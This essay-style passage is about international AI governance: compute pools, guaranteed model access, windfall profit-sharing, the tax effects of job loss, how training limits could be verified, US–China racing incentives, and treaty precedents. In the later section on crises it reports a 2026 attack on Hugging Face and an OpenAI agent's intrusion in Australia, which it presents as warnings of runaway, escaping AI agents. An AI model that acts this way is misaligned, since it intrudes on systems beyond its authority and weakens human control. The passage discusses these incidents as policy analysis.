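Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, Xinhua reports. A pool makes economic sense because a small country might need a large cluster for only a few weeks a year. It could also make a limit easier to enforce, since inspectors would check one shared site instead of a dozen national ones.

The amounts under discussion are small, though. At roughly $31,000 per H100, the $3 billion in initial pledges proposed for the UN's capacity-building fund would buy about 96,000 chips, less than half the number in xAI's Colossus in March 2025. The fund would also need to spend heavily on buildings, electricity and training, so it could afford fewer chips than that. A pool could support thousands of projects like the Twi model, but it could not close the gap with the leading companies.

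The members would also have to agree on where to put the chips and who may use them first. The host government could favour its own researchers or cut off a neighbour during a dispute. Chips wear out and become outdated, so donors would have to keep paying for replacements. Above all, the US government would still decide whether members could buy American chips for the pool.

### Sharing models

A cheaper approach is to guarantee countries access to models that others have built. UN Secretary-General Guterres called in July for "locked-in access" for developing countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. A treaty might, for instance, require developers to offer every member government their latest models at a capped price.

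The guarantee would matter most when the supplier's government wanted to break it. Görgen writes that an American order in June 2026 pulled a frontier model from the world market. A clinic that relied on that model would have had to replace it immediately. The World Bank suggests buying from several countries and making sure that one supplier's model can replace another's. This protects well against losing a single supplier, but it would help less if the leading countries restricted their best models together.

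Guaranteed access could also conflict with safety. If every member government had a right to use a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first limited to trusted partners, some would use it to attack their neighbours or spy on their critics. But if only rich countries' banks can use the best AI to find their own security flaws, banks elsewhere become easier targets. A reasonable compromise would reserve some access for hospitals, banks and power companies in poorer countries, under the same checks as everyone else.

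Nobody can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, even if the supplier changes its mind. The university in Accra could keep its Twi model whatever happened in Washington or Beijing. A ban on releasing weights would therefore hurt countries that can't build their own models more than it would hurt the countries that lead in AI. UNDP also wants countries to cooperate on open models.

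The same permanence makes open release dangerous for the most capable systems. Governments could delay release until defenders had prepared. A delay works well for flaws that people can fix, such as software vulnerabilities, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen may be just as dangerous two years later. Open weights also don't come with the chips needed to run them for millions of users.

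### Sharing the profits

If most countries can't own frontier AI, they might still receive some of the money it makes. The best-known plan is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. Companies should be more willing to sign early, while none of them knows whether it will have to pay.

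O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the idea with rates that work like income-tax brackets and depend on profits as a share of the world's total economic output. The company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion and a company makes $2 trillion in a year, it owes:

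| Part of the profit | Share of world output | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| Next $1.08 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| Last $800 billion | Above 1% | 20% | $160 billion |
| Total: $2 trillion | About 1.7% | 8.5% overall | $170.8 billion |

That would come to about $21 per person worldwide, or much more per person if it went only to the poorest. A company with $200 billion in profits would owe just $800 million. The clause is insurance against an extreme future and would do almost nothing about inequality today.

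It could fail even in that future. A company might move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed. If several developers competed hard, prices would fall and the gains would go mainly to their customers, most of whom might be in rich countries. Someone would also have to decide who received the money, and a corrupt government might steal it. Most seriously, a company with $2 trillion in annual profits, and perhaps the best AI in the world, could be too powerful for any court to make it pay.

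Forethought's proposed joint project would give part ownership to countries that respected its training limit, so they wouldn't depend on a company's later generosity. But they would have little say, because together they would own only 10% and the US would own a majority.

### Workers inside each country

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, and AP reports that they include executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

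The MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) says AI could bring both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build incentives and institutions that make AI "complement" people. The request is broad enough to be easy to sign, but Görgen complains that it gives nobody a specific duty. He also objects to the phrase "our economy", because workers in the Global South could lose their jobs while the profits go elsewhere.

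So far, the evidence from the United States is much milder than the warning. In August, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap between young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI and their peers had widened to 19%, from 16% in an earlier version of the study. Companies may be using AI for tasks they used to give to beginners, although a weak job market for new graduates could explain some of the gap.

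International rules can do little about how a country divides its own income. National parliaments set taxes and unemployment benefits, and a rich country can support its displaced workers without a treaty. But if governments agreed to slow AI development, workers would have more time to retrain.

Countries need one another most on tax. If a call centre in Manila replaces its staff with an American AI model, money that used to pay Filipino wages becomes revenue for a company in California. The Philippines loses the jobs and the income tax from them, just when it needs to help the people who were laid off. It could tax the American company's sales, but the US government might respond with tariffs. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

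In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate, which would give companies less reason to move profits to tax havens. The United States later won an exemption from the main rules for its multinationals. A similar agreement on AI profits would have to cover those companies to raise much money for the Philippines.

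## Can an agreement be checked without mass surveillance?

Any agreement to limit frontier AI needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. Critics of a global authority fear that this would lead to mass surveillance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) why some technologies might leave governments little choice but to adopt it.

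Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey, but one could be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A student could then destroy a city, and no government could confiscate all the glass.

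His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, governments can't reliably cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

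Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and the police would have to stop each of them beforehand. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and an officer steps in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that the system would take less than 1% of world output if its cost fell to about $140 per person a year.

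Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that even an unused surveillance system would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for a later government to switch on. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that surveillance could produce some of the people it is supposed to stop, because totalitarian rule radicalises its victims. He would rather map possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones. An online essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, though that is less reassuring if one person is enough to cause it. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

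### Does frontier AI fit the hypothesis?

The case for watching everyone depends on the dangerous ingredients being everywhere, like glass. The ingredients for training a frontier model are not. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The time that a training run takes is then:

- **100,000 chips, 10²⁶ FLOP:** 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
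- **16 chips, 10²⁴ FLOP:** 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 156 million seconds, or about five years.

The second case combines the MIRI draft treaty's limits on unmonitored clusters and on training. Faster, less precise arithmetic could shorten the five years to about two, but that is still a long time to run a secret project for a model that would be well behind the frontier.

The larger site would also be hard to hide. If its chips used as much power as those in xAI's Colossus, it would draw 150 megawatts, as much as 125,000 households. The 16-chip cluster would draw as much power as 20 households.

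Frontier training therefore doesn't resemble easy nukes at present. Those who could do something dangerous with it are mostly governments and large companies, which have strong reasons to keep building. Bostrom treats this as a separate kind of vulnerability and lists AI among the technologies that might cause it. He doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help much, because governments lack a reliable way to make one another keep an agreement. A finished model is closer to easy nukes, since a few chips can run it.

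### What inspectors need to find out

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, examine how to check work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Owners of large clusters would declare what chips they had and what they did with them. Inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

1. Did the owner really do the work it declared?
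2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres also do something else?
4. Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or many small clusters that add up to one?

A cheat would choose the kind of violation that inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching violations of the first three kinds and a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, a careful cheat would build a hidden site and face a 30% chance of being caught. Better meters in the declared data centres would not raise that chance.

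To find the chips, inspectors could start with sales records. Very few factories make advanced chips, so officials could give each new chip an identity that is hard to fake and follow random samples from the factory to the scrapyard. Chips already sold are harder to track, especially if they were smuggled. Inspectors can use satellites to look for large buildings and the heat they give off, and unusual electricity use can point to an undeclared site. These methods need little or no help from the country under suspicion, but they reveal almost nothing about what the chips are computing.

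Inspectors have to go inside a data centre to count its chips and check that nobody has removed any. The nearest precedent is the work of the IAEA. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one for lessons about AI. IAEA inspectors compare nuclear plants with their plans, sometimes during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes. They also leave cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Inspectors could use the same methods in data centres.

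Records of the computation can show what the chips did. A developer would save copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on chips they trusted and check that the results roughly matched. Power meters would help them catch undeclared work. If the declared training should have used 70 gigawatt-hours and the chips used 100, the owner would have to explain the other 30.

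Devices attached to the cables between chips could also record samples of the data passing through. Security features inside a chip could sign a certificate of exactly which program the chip ran.

People may notice violations that technical monitoring misses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. A government that wanted to break an agreement would need many such people, as well as the data centre's builders and technicians, to keep quiet. Inspectors could interview staff regularly, and rewards or anonymous reporting could encourage whistleblowers. This protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

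| Method | What it can reveal | State of readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Where new chips went | Feasible for new chips, much harder for old ones |
| Satellite and electricity data | Large undeclared sites | Available, but can miss a well-hidden site |
| Inspections and cameras | Number of chips, signs of tampering | Used for decades in the nuclear industry |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a declaration is true | Needs research on false records |
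| Power sensors on chips | Undeclared work | Needs research and large-scale manufacture |
| Devices on network cables | Data moving between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features in chips | Which programs ran | Some exist, but hackers could probably defeat them |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Any kind of violation | Available, but of uncertain reliability |

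A party to the agreement could cheat by lying in its declarations, hiding its chips or scattering them. Combining verification methods makes all of this harder. For example, someone who tampered with a sensor might need help from several engineers, any of whom could report the tampering.

### Is the technology ready?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody could verify most rules about what happens inside a data centre in 2025, but that governments could do so after about five years of serious effort. A joint project would be easier to verify, since its members would already see enough of the work to know whether anyone was misusing their money or chips. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would probably remain very hard to verify, because armies won't let rivals examine their weapons.

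Harack and colleagues reached this fairly hopeful conclusion despite pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses. But five years is only their estimate, and nobody has tested a complete system against a determined government.

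Baker and colleagues came to a similar view after reviewing the research and interviewing 18 experts. They outlined a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around most of the technical checks until researchers make much more progress. Miles Brundage is an author of both studies, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

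The studies differ more on how quickly governments could start. Harack and colleagues think companies might design and install monitoring devices outside the chips with as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues point out that precise monitoring might require a sensor for each of several million chips, and that the best network devices would require changes to hardware whose designs are secret. Their caution seems justified, since making one good device is much easier than installing millions.

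Relying on the chips themselves to verify compliance would take even longer. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel component that had passed a demanding certification. If AI chips had a similar flaw built in, owners might have to replace them. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Researchers have had little money for any of this. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading family of monitoring devices, while companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for US government support. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification technology would let the two countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

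### Testing a model without seeing it

Data centres hold secrets worth stealing, such as the weights of a frontier model, which are the product of billions of dollars of work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore says that an ideal scheme would prove that one side was following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. A UN advisory board wants the same combination, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

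Harack and colleagues propose that rival governments build and guard a neutral data centre together. Suppose a treaty requires every large model to pass a test of whether it would help someone make a pathogen. The check could work like this:

1. **Sealing.** While the developer trains the model, monitored hardware calculates a short code from the model's file. Any change to the file would produce a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. Cryptographers call this a commitment.
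2. **Transfer.** The developer sends an encrypted copy of the model to the neutral data centre.
3. **Matching.** Computers there calculate the code again. If it matches, the developer has sent the model it really trained and not a harmless substitute.
4. **Testing.** The computers put the other government's questions to the model. The developer doesn't see the questions, so it can't train the model to cheat, and the other government doesn't see the model.
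5. **Result.** Only "pass" or "fail" leaves the building.

Limiting each test result to pass or fail protects the model, because each result carries one bit of information and a one-terabyte model has eight trillion. A dishonest tester who used every result to smuggle out one bit of the file would need about 22 million years to copy it all at 1,000 tests a day. Short secrets are harder to protect, since a 2,000-character description of a training method would take only 16 days at the same rate. The developer would therefore also need to limit the number of tests and make sure they couldn't be used to find such secrets.

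Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets people run an agreed program on data they can't read. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it for safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. This suggests it works between organisations that broadly trust each other, but a hostile intelligence service would have far more skill and motivation to break it.

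### Who limits the inspectors?

Arms-control treaties have long allowed countries to protect secrets during inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government facing a surprise inspection can negotiate "managed access", under which it may cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching every room. In return, it has to make a reasonable effort to answer their concerns in other ways. Host countries also provide escorts for nuclear inspectors.

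An AI agreement could adopt these practices and add others. Sensors could have no internet connection, so that nobody could use them to spy remotely or shut down a data centre. Both sides could examine the sensors' designs and take apart a random sample. Most importantly, the treaty could exempt small clusters. Baker and colleagues consider only workloads that use thousands of chips, partly because checking smaller ones would intrude on small companies and home computers.

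Inspectors become much more dangerous if they can also punish countries. Engineers could design chips that stop working unless the inspectorate keeps renewing their licence. This would deal with hidden data centres, but it would also let whoever controlled the licences switch off a country's AI during a dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting inspectors see each licence request without being able to refuse it. The IAEA has no power to shut down nuclear facilities. It reports apparent violations, and governments decide how to respond.

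Bostrom calls a similar idea "structured transparency". Several independent groups would have to agree before anyone could use a surveillance system, and each official would see only what a particular decision required. The safeguard depends on the groups staying independent, because a party that controlled them all could grant every approval itself.

### Why China and the companies object

Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Using a neutral data centre might resolve this objection, because no foreign official would see the weights. But China would have to trust that the equipment couldn't secretly copy them. Harack and colleagues admit that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese officials would therefore have good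 reason to distrust security features designed by Nvidia, as American officials would with Huawei's.

Simpler equipment could reduce this problem. A power meter or network recorder doesn't need the most advanced chips, so the two countries could make it together in an older factory and each inspect the results. This is a strong argument for putting the monitoring equipment outside the AI chips.

Military data centres would be harder to include. Neither government is likely to show a rival what its intelligence agencies are computing, yet exempting those sites would leave an obvious place to break the rules. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check and seal before the owner moved them to a secret location. The inspectors could not visit after the move, so they would have to rely on their seals and sensors.

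Even a list of civilian sites could be sensitive, since an enemy might use it to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Companies have their own reasons to resist inspections. Chatham House points out that competition rewards secrecy and speed, and they threaten both. A leaked training method could help a rival catch up, and fitting sensors might delay a new data centre. Chip companies could benefit, however, because the US government might let Nvidia sell to more foreign customers if it could verify how they used American chips. That would not help AI developers worried about their secrets, so governments would probably have to require inspections by law.

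### When dangerous AI becomes small

All these safeguards work best when there are only a few large sites to check. Better algorithms will let more and smaller sites train equally capable models. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, training a model of the same ability will take 1/27 as much computing power after three years. The table shows the effect on a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, assuming the chips stay the same.

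| | FLOP needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 29 days | About 7,900 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 26 hours | About 290 |
| After six years | 1.4 × 10²³ | 57 minutes | About 11 |

After six years, someone could train the model on a cluster too small for even the MIRI draft to monitor. Tripling every year is at the slow end of the range Barnett cites. At the fast end, sixtyfold a year, only about 18 months of progress would let 16 chips train the model in a year. These trends may not last, and today's 10²⁶-FLOP models may not be very dangerous.

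Suppose the trend continued and governments kept trying to enforce a fixed limit on AI ability. At first they would inspect a few dozen enormous sites, which would hardly affect anyone who didn't work there. Once a few hundred chips were enough to exceed the limit, they would have to inspect universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies. Once a dozen were enough, they would need to know what was in people's offices and basements. Barnett suggests that internet providers might look for traffic patterns that reveal many small clusters working together. Providers wouldn't necessarily have to read anyone's messages, but they would be monitoring people nobody suspected of anything.

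A dangerous open-weight model would bring this stage much sooner, because criminals wouldn't have to train their own. Counting chips would hardly help, since a chemist and a poisoner could use the same hardware. AI would then resemble Bostrom's easy nukes, because inspectors would have to know what people were asking the model to do, which for many users would be as intrusive as reading their letters.

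Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably can't enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the newest and most capable systems, so that people have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or research, but monitoring researchers would require much of the surveillance that a focus on chips avoids.

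Governments could sometimes control a different ingredient. Someone who gets an AI's help to design a pathogen still has to make it, and Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, rather than anyone being able to buy a machine. Checking orders for dangerous DNA would intrude on far fewer people than checking every conversation with a chatbot. Cyberattacks need no such ingredient, so protection would depend mostly on fixing vulnerable software before attackers had models good enough to exploit it.

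## Will rival powers agree, and what if rules stay divided?

Even a treaty that inspectors could verify would need rival governments to sign it, above all the United States and China. Each may want limits on AI but refuse them for fear that the other will carry on without limits.

### When does racing pay?

Suppose two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or race. The scores below are invented for illustration. Higher scores are better, and p is the chance that a country racing alone causes a disaster that leaves it with nothing.

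| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 8 each | A gets 1, B gets 10 × (1 − p) |
| **A races** | A gets 10 × (1 − p), B gets 1 | 3 each |

If B races, A should race too, because 3 is better than 1. If B restrains its developers, A gets 8 for doing the same and 10 × (1 − p) for racing, so racing is better whenever p is below 0.2. In that case, both countries race whatever they expect the other to do, and each gets 3 instead of the 8 it would get if both restrained their developers.

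Above 0.2, the best reply to restraint is restraint, but the best reply to racing is still to race. Both outcomes are stable, so the choice depends on trust. If A thinks B will restrain its developers with probability q, A does better by restraining its own when:

8q + (1 − q) > 10(1 − p)q + 3(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 0.2 ÷ p

If the chance of disaster is 25%, holding back makes sense for A only if it is more than 80% sure that B will too. At 40%, A needs to be only 50% sure. But both governments have to see the danger. If B thinks the risk is 10%, it will race, and A does best to race as well, however high it thinks the risk is.

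Inspections can help even when governments think AI is fairly safe. At p = 0.1, a country that secretly broke an agreement would get 9. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching it early enough for the other country to catch up, leaving both with 3. Cheating is then worth 9 − 6d, which is less than 8 once d exceeds one in six. But if winning alone were worth 20 instead of 10, d would have to exceed two in three. Leaders who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would therefore demand much better inspections.

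The example leaves out companies, other countries and the chance to change course later. It also keeps the score for a joint race at 3, however dangerous AI becomes. If that score were below 1 and p were above 0.2, each country would do better to stop even if the other didn't.

In November, American and Chinese leaders talked as if they disagreed about the danger, the prize or both. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hopes the two governments' new dialogue will "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Preventing such a misunderstanding would raise q in the example.

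The chip dispute, however, weakens trust. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same week the two presidents promised more cooperation on AI.

The United States and China have found it easier to agree where neither expects to gain much by refusing. Bessent said that competition would not affect their understanding on keeping humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Keeping humans involved in military decisions does not threaten that lead the way a limit on frontier training would.

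### Does agreement need a crisis?

Frightening events might change both governments' estimates of the danger at once. In a March paper for Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued that lasting global rules for AI may emerge only after a crisis. They expect governments to act when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the drawbacks of cooperating.

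Until then, the paper argues, they have little reason to act. The United States can already regulate its own companies, so a treaty would mostly limit its options. Companies also far outspend regulators. Chatham House compares the €1 billion that the EU set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act with an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. Governments can't even agree on the facts, partly because the companies hold most of the evidence.

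The paper cites the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as a precedent. Chatham House points out that experts had long understood the risks, but political resistance collapsed only after a visible failure. Within five months of the explosion, governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. A treaty on reactor safety took until 1994, and under it governments review one another's reports instead of sending inspectors.

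Covid-19, which the paper also examines, is a less encouraging example. The pandemic killed millions, yet governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. They left the hardest part, how to share pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, for later talks.

The paper appeared before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so events since then have tested its argument. The UN's scientific panel called the attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Australia then disclosed that it had also suffered an intrusion by an OpenAI agent.

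Declarations followed quickly, including the Nordic call, the White House accord and the Bridgetown text. On 16 November, ten countries, including the United States and the United Arab Emirates, signed a San Francisco Declaration that commits them to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) also describes a Children First Declaration, signed in Paris, on shielding minors from untested models. The most concrete result was the US–China incident channel, which the two governments agreed on about two and a half months after the attack. No binding treaty on frontier AI appears to have followed.

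Talks on AI weapons also produced little, despite starting early. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation says in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the UN's discussions of AI go back to 2013, when a human rights expert raised concerns about autonomous weapons. Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting them. On 21 November, governments instead gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

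Supporters of the crisis argument can reply that the summer's incidents were too small to produce a treaty. Nobody is known to have died, and an Australian review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. They may be right, but unless they say in advance how bad a crisis has to be, they could give the same reply after any crisis that failed to produce a treaty.

Four months is also a short time. After Chernobyl, even the simple duty to report accidents took five months. The incident channel arrived sooner but, unlike the nuclear convention, began without a public definition of what each side must report.

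A crisis could also make agreement harder. Suppose an attack by runaway agents raised both governments' estimate of p from 25% to 40%, so that each needed only 50% trust in the other to hold back. If each also suspected the other of launching the attack, that trust might fall to 30%, and both would race. Chatham House draws warnings as well as good practice from past crises, and accepts that crises often lead to some governance, but not reliably to good governance.

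Preparation may matter as much as the shock. Countries agreed quickly on the convention on reporting nuclear accidents, partly because the IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on the subject in January 1985. The Option Space, a newsletter, likewise argues that warning shots lead to international cooperation only when the right conditions are already in place.

Chatham House therefore wants officials to draft agreements in calm periods and leave the most divisive questions, such as enforcement, until later. For AI, they could start with a short text that defines a reportable incident and sets a deadline for reporting it. Governments could sign it within weeks of the next escape, when they might otherwise adopt whatever proposal was available.

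### What earlier agreements needed

The atomic bombing of Japan was a far greater shock than anything AI has caused, and the first attempt at international control of nuclear technology still failed. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining uranium to running reactors. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto.

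| Precedent | Trigger | Time to agreement | Inspection powers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Atomic bombing of Japan in 1945 | Never agreed | Free access for inspectors | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| IAEA and non-proliferation treaty | Spread of nuclear technology and new countries testing bombs | 3 years from Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to the agency's statute, 15 to the treaty | Checks on declared material, with wider access in countries that accept it | Nine countries have the bomb; Iraq and North Korea cheated |
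| Chemical Weapons Convention | Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s and the end of the Cold War | 12 years from the first working group in 1980 | Routine visits, and surprise inspections that no member is known to have requested | Members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria used gas after joining |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | A 1974 scientific warning and the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 | 13 years from the warning, 2 from the discovery | None; countries report their own figures | Countries ended nearly all production, though some Chinese factories cheated |

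The Baruch Plan failed largely because neither side would give anything up first, and an AI agreement could fail for the same reason. If China opened its data centres before the United States eased its chip controls, it would risk its secrets with only a promise in return. If the United States went first, China could keep the chips and refuse the inspectors. It would be safer for both countries to take small steps on the same day, such as each admitting inspectors to one data centre, then to five.

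A limit on AI may be easier for China to accept than the 1946 plan was for the Soviet Union. Only the United States had the bomb then, so the Soviet Union was being asked to stop before it had caught up. Chinese AI developers are only months behind, so a limit would leave them closer to the leaders than the Soviet Union would have been. But Baruch was offering to hand over a government programme, whereas most frontier AI developers today are private companies.

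By 1953, the hope of international control had faded. Eisenhower instead offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up seeking a bomb, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman recounts in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026). That approach did a great deal to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them now.

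Chesterman thinks the nuclear comparison has obvious limits, because nuclear energy involves a defined set of techniques and specific, scarce materials, while AI has countless uses and is difficult to contain. Containment is mainly a problem for finished models, because a thief can copy one without leaving anything missing for an inspector to notice. The non-proliferation treaty was also meant mainly to stop other countries from joining the nuclear powers, whereas the main worry with frontier AI is the leaders' own programmes.

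The Chemical Weapons Convention bound the leading powers, but they gave up weapons that their generals could do without. Chemical companies made little money from poison gas and had good reason to avoid association with it. AI, by contrast, is central to both countries' economic and military plans. The convention is therefore a better model for a ban on one use, such as the ban on AI-made biological weapons that Amodei suggested, than for a limit on training. The failure of the weapons talks in November suggests that even a narrow ban will be hard to achieve if armies want what it would prohibit.

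The Montreal Protocol had the best results of the four, with the least inspection. A few companies made most of the chemicals that destroy ozone and were developing substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and breaking the rules gave no military advantage. When factories in eastern China secretly went on making one of the chemicals, scientists detected it in the air over neighbouring countries. Frontier AI has no substitute that offers the same benefits without the danger, and air monitoring can't detect a secret algorithm.

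Judging by these precedents, a duty to report incidents looks achievable within a year or two, and a ban on a few uses looks possible over a longer period. A limit on frontier training is more like the Baruch Plan, because governments would have to give up something they think could decide who dominates the world.

Postponing the details would also risk never settling them. The 1945 UN Charter required governments to negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" to supply the Security Council with armed forces, but Chesterman notes that they have never concluded one.

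### One institution or many?

If the major powers don't agree on a treaty, the world will keep its present collection of overlapping bodies. Singapore's foreign minister thinks it is too late to ask for a pause but that new institutions could still help (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Governments then have to decide how much to centralise these institutions. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws six criteria for that decision from the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

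| Criterion | Which it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental negotiators avoid measures that might clash with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
| Cost and participation | One body | Small countries struggle to take part in hundreds of environmental agreements |
| Slowness and brittleness | Many bodies | In 1947, 19 countries cut tariffs by 26% in 8 months; from 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to cut them by 38% |
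| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Either | Campaigners left stalled UN talks on landmines and won a ban elsewhere |
| Coordination | Either | Separate trade deals gradually merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

AI looks like a particularly bad candidate for one central body because negotiations would probably be slow. Cihon and colleagues expect talks to drag on when a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI. A central body could also fail badly, since everything would depend on it, whereas a system of separate bodies would fail completely only if they all failed together.

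It is less clear whether companies and powerful countries could more easily capture a single body or many. A single body gives lobbyists one place to go. But with twenty bodies, a small country like Barbados can't send people to every meeting the way Google and the US government can.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation to reduce that risk. In the meantime, they would monitor whether the existing bodies work well together.

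The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expresses more confidence that a system of many institutions suits AI governance, for three reasons. Governments need to make progress on several problems at once, including scientific advice, access and military uses, and different bodies can specialise in different problems. Membership can vary, so that all countries discuss sharing the benefits while a smaller group with the necessary skills works on testing. And governments can begin with non-binding promises instead of waiting years for a treaty.

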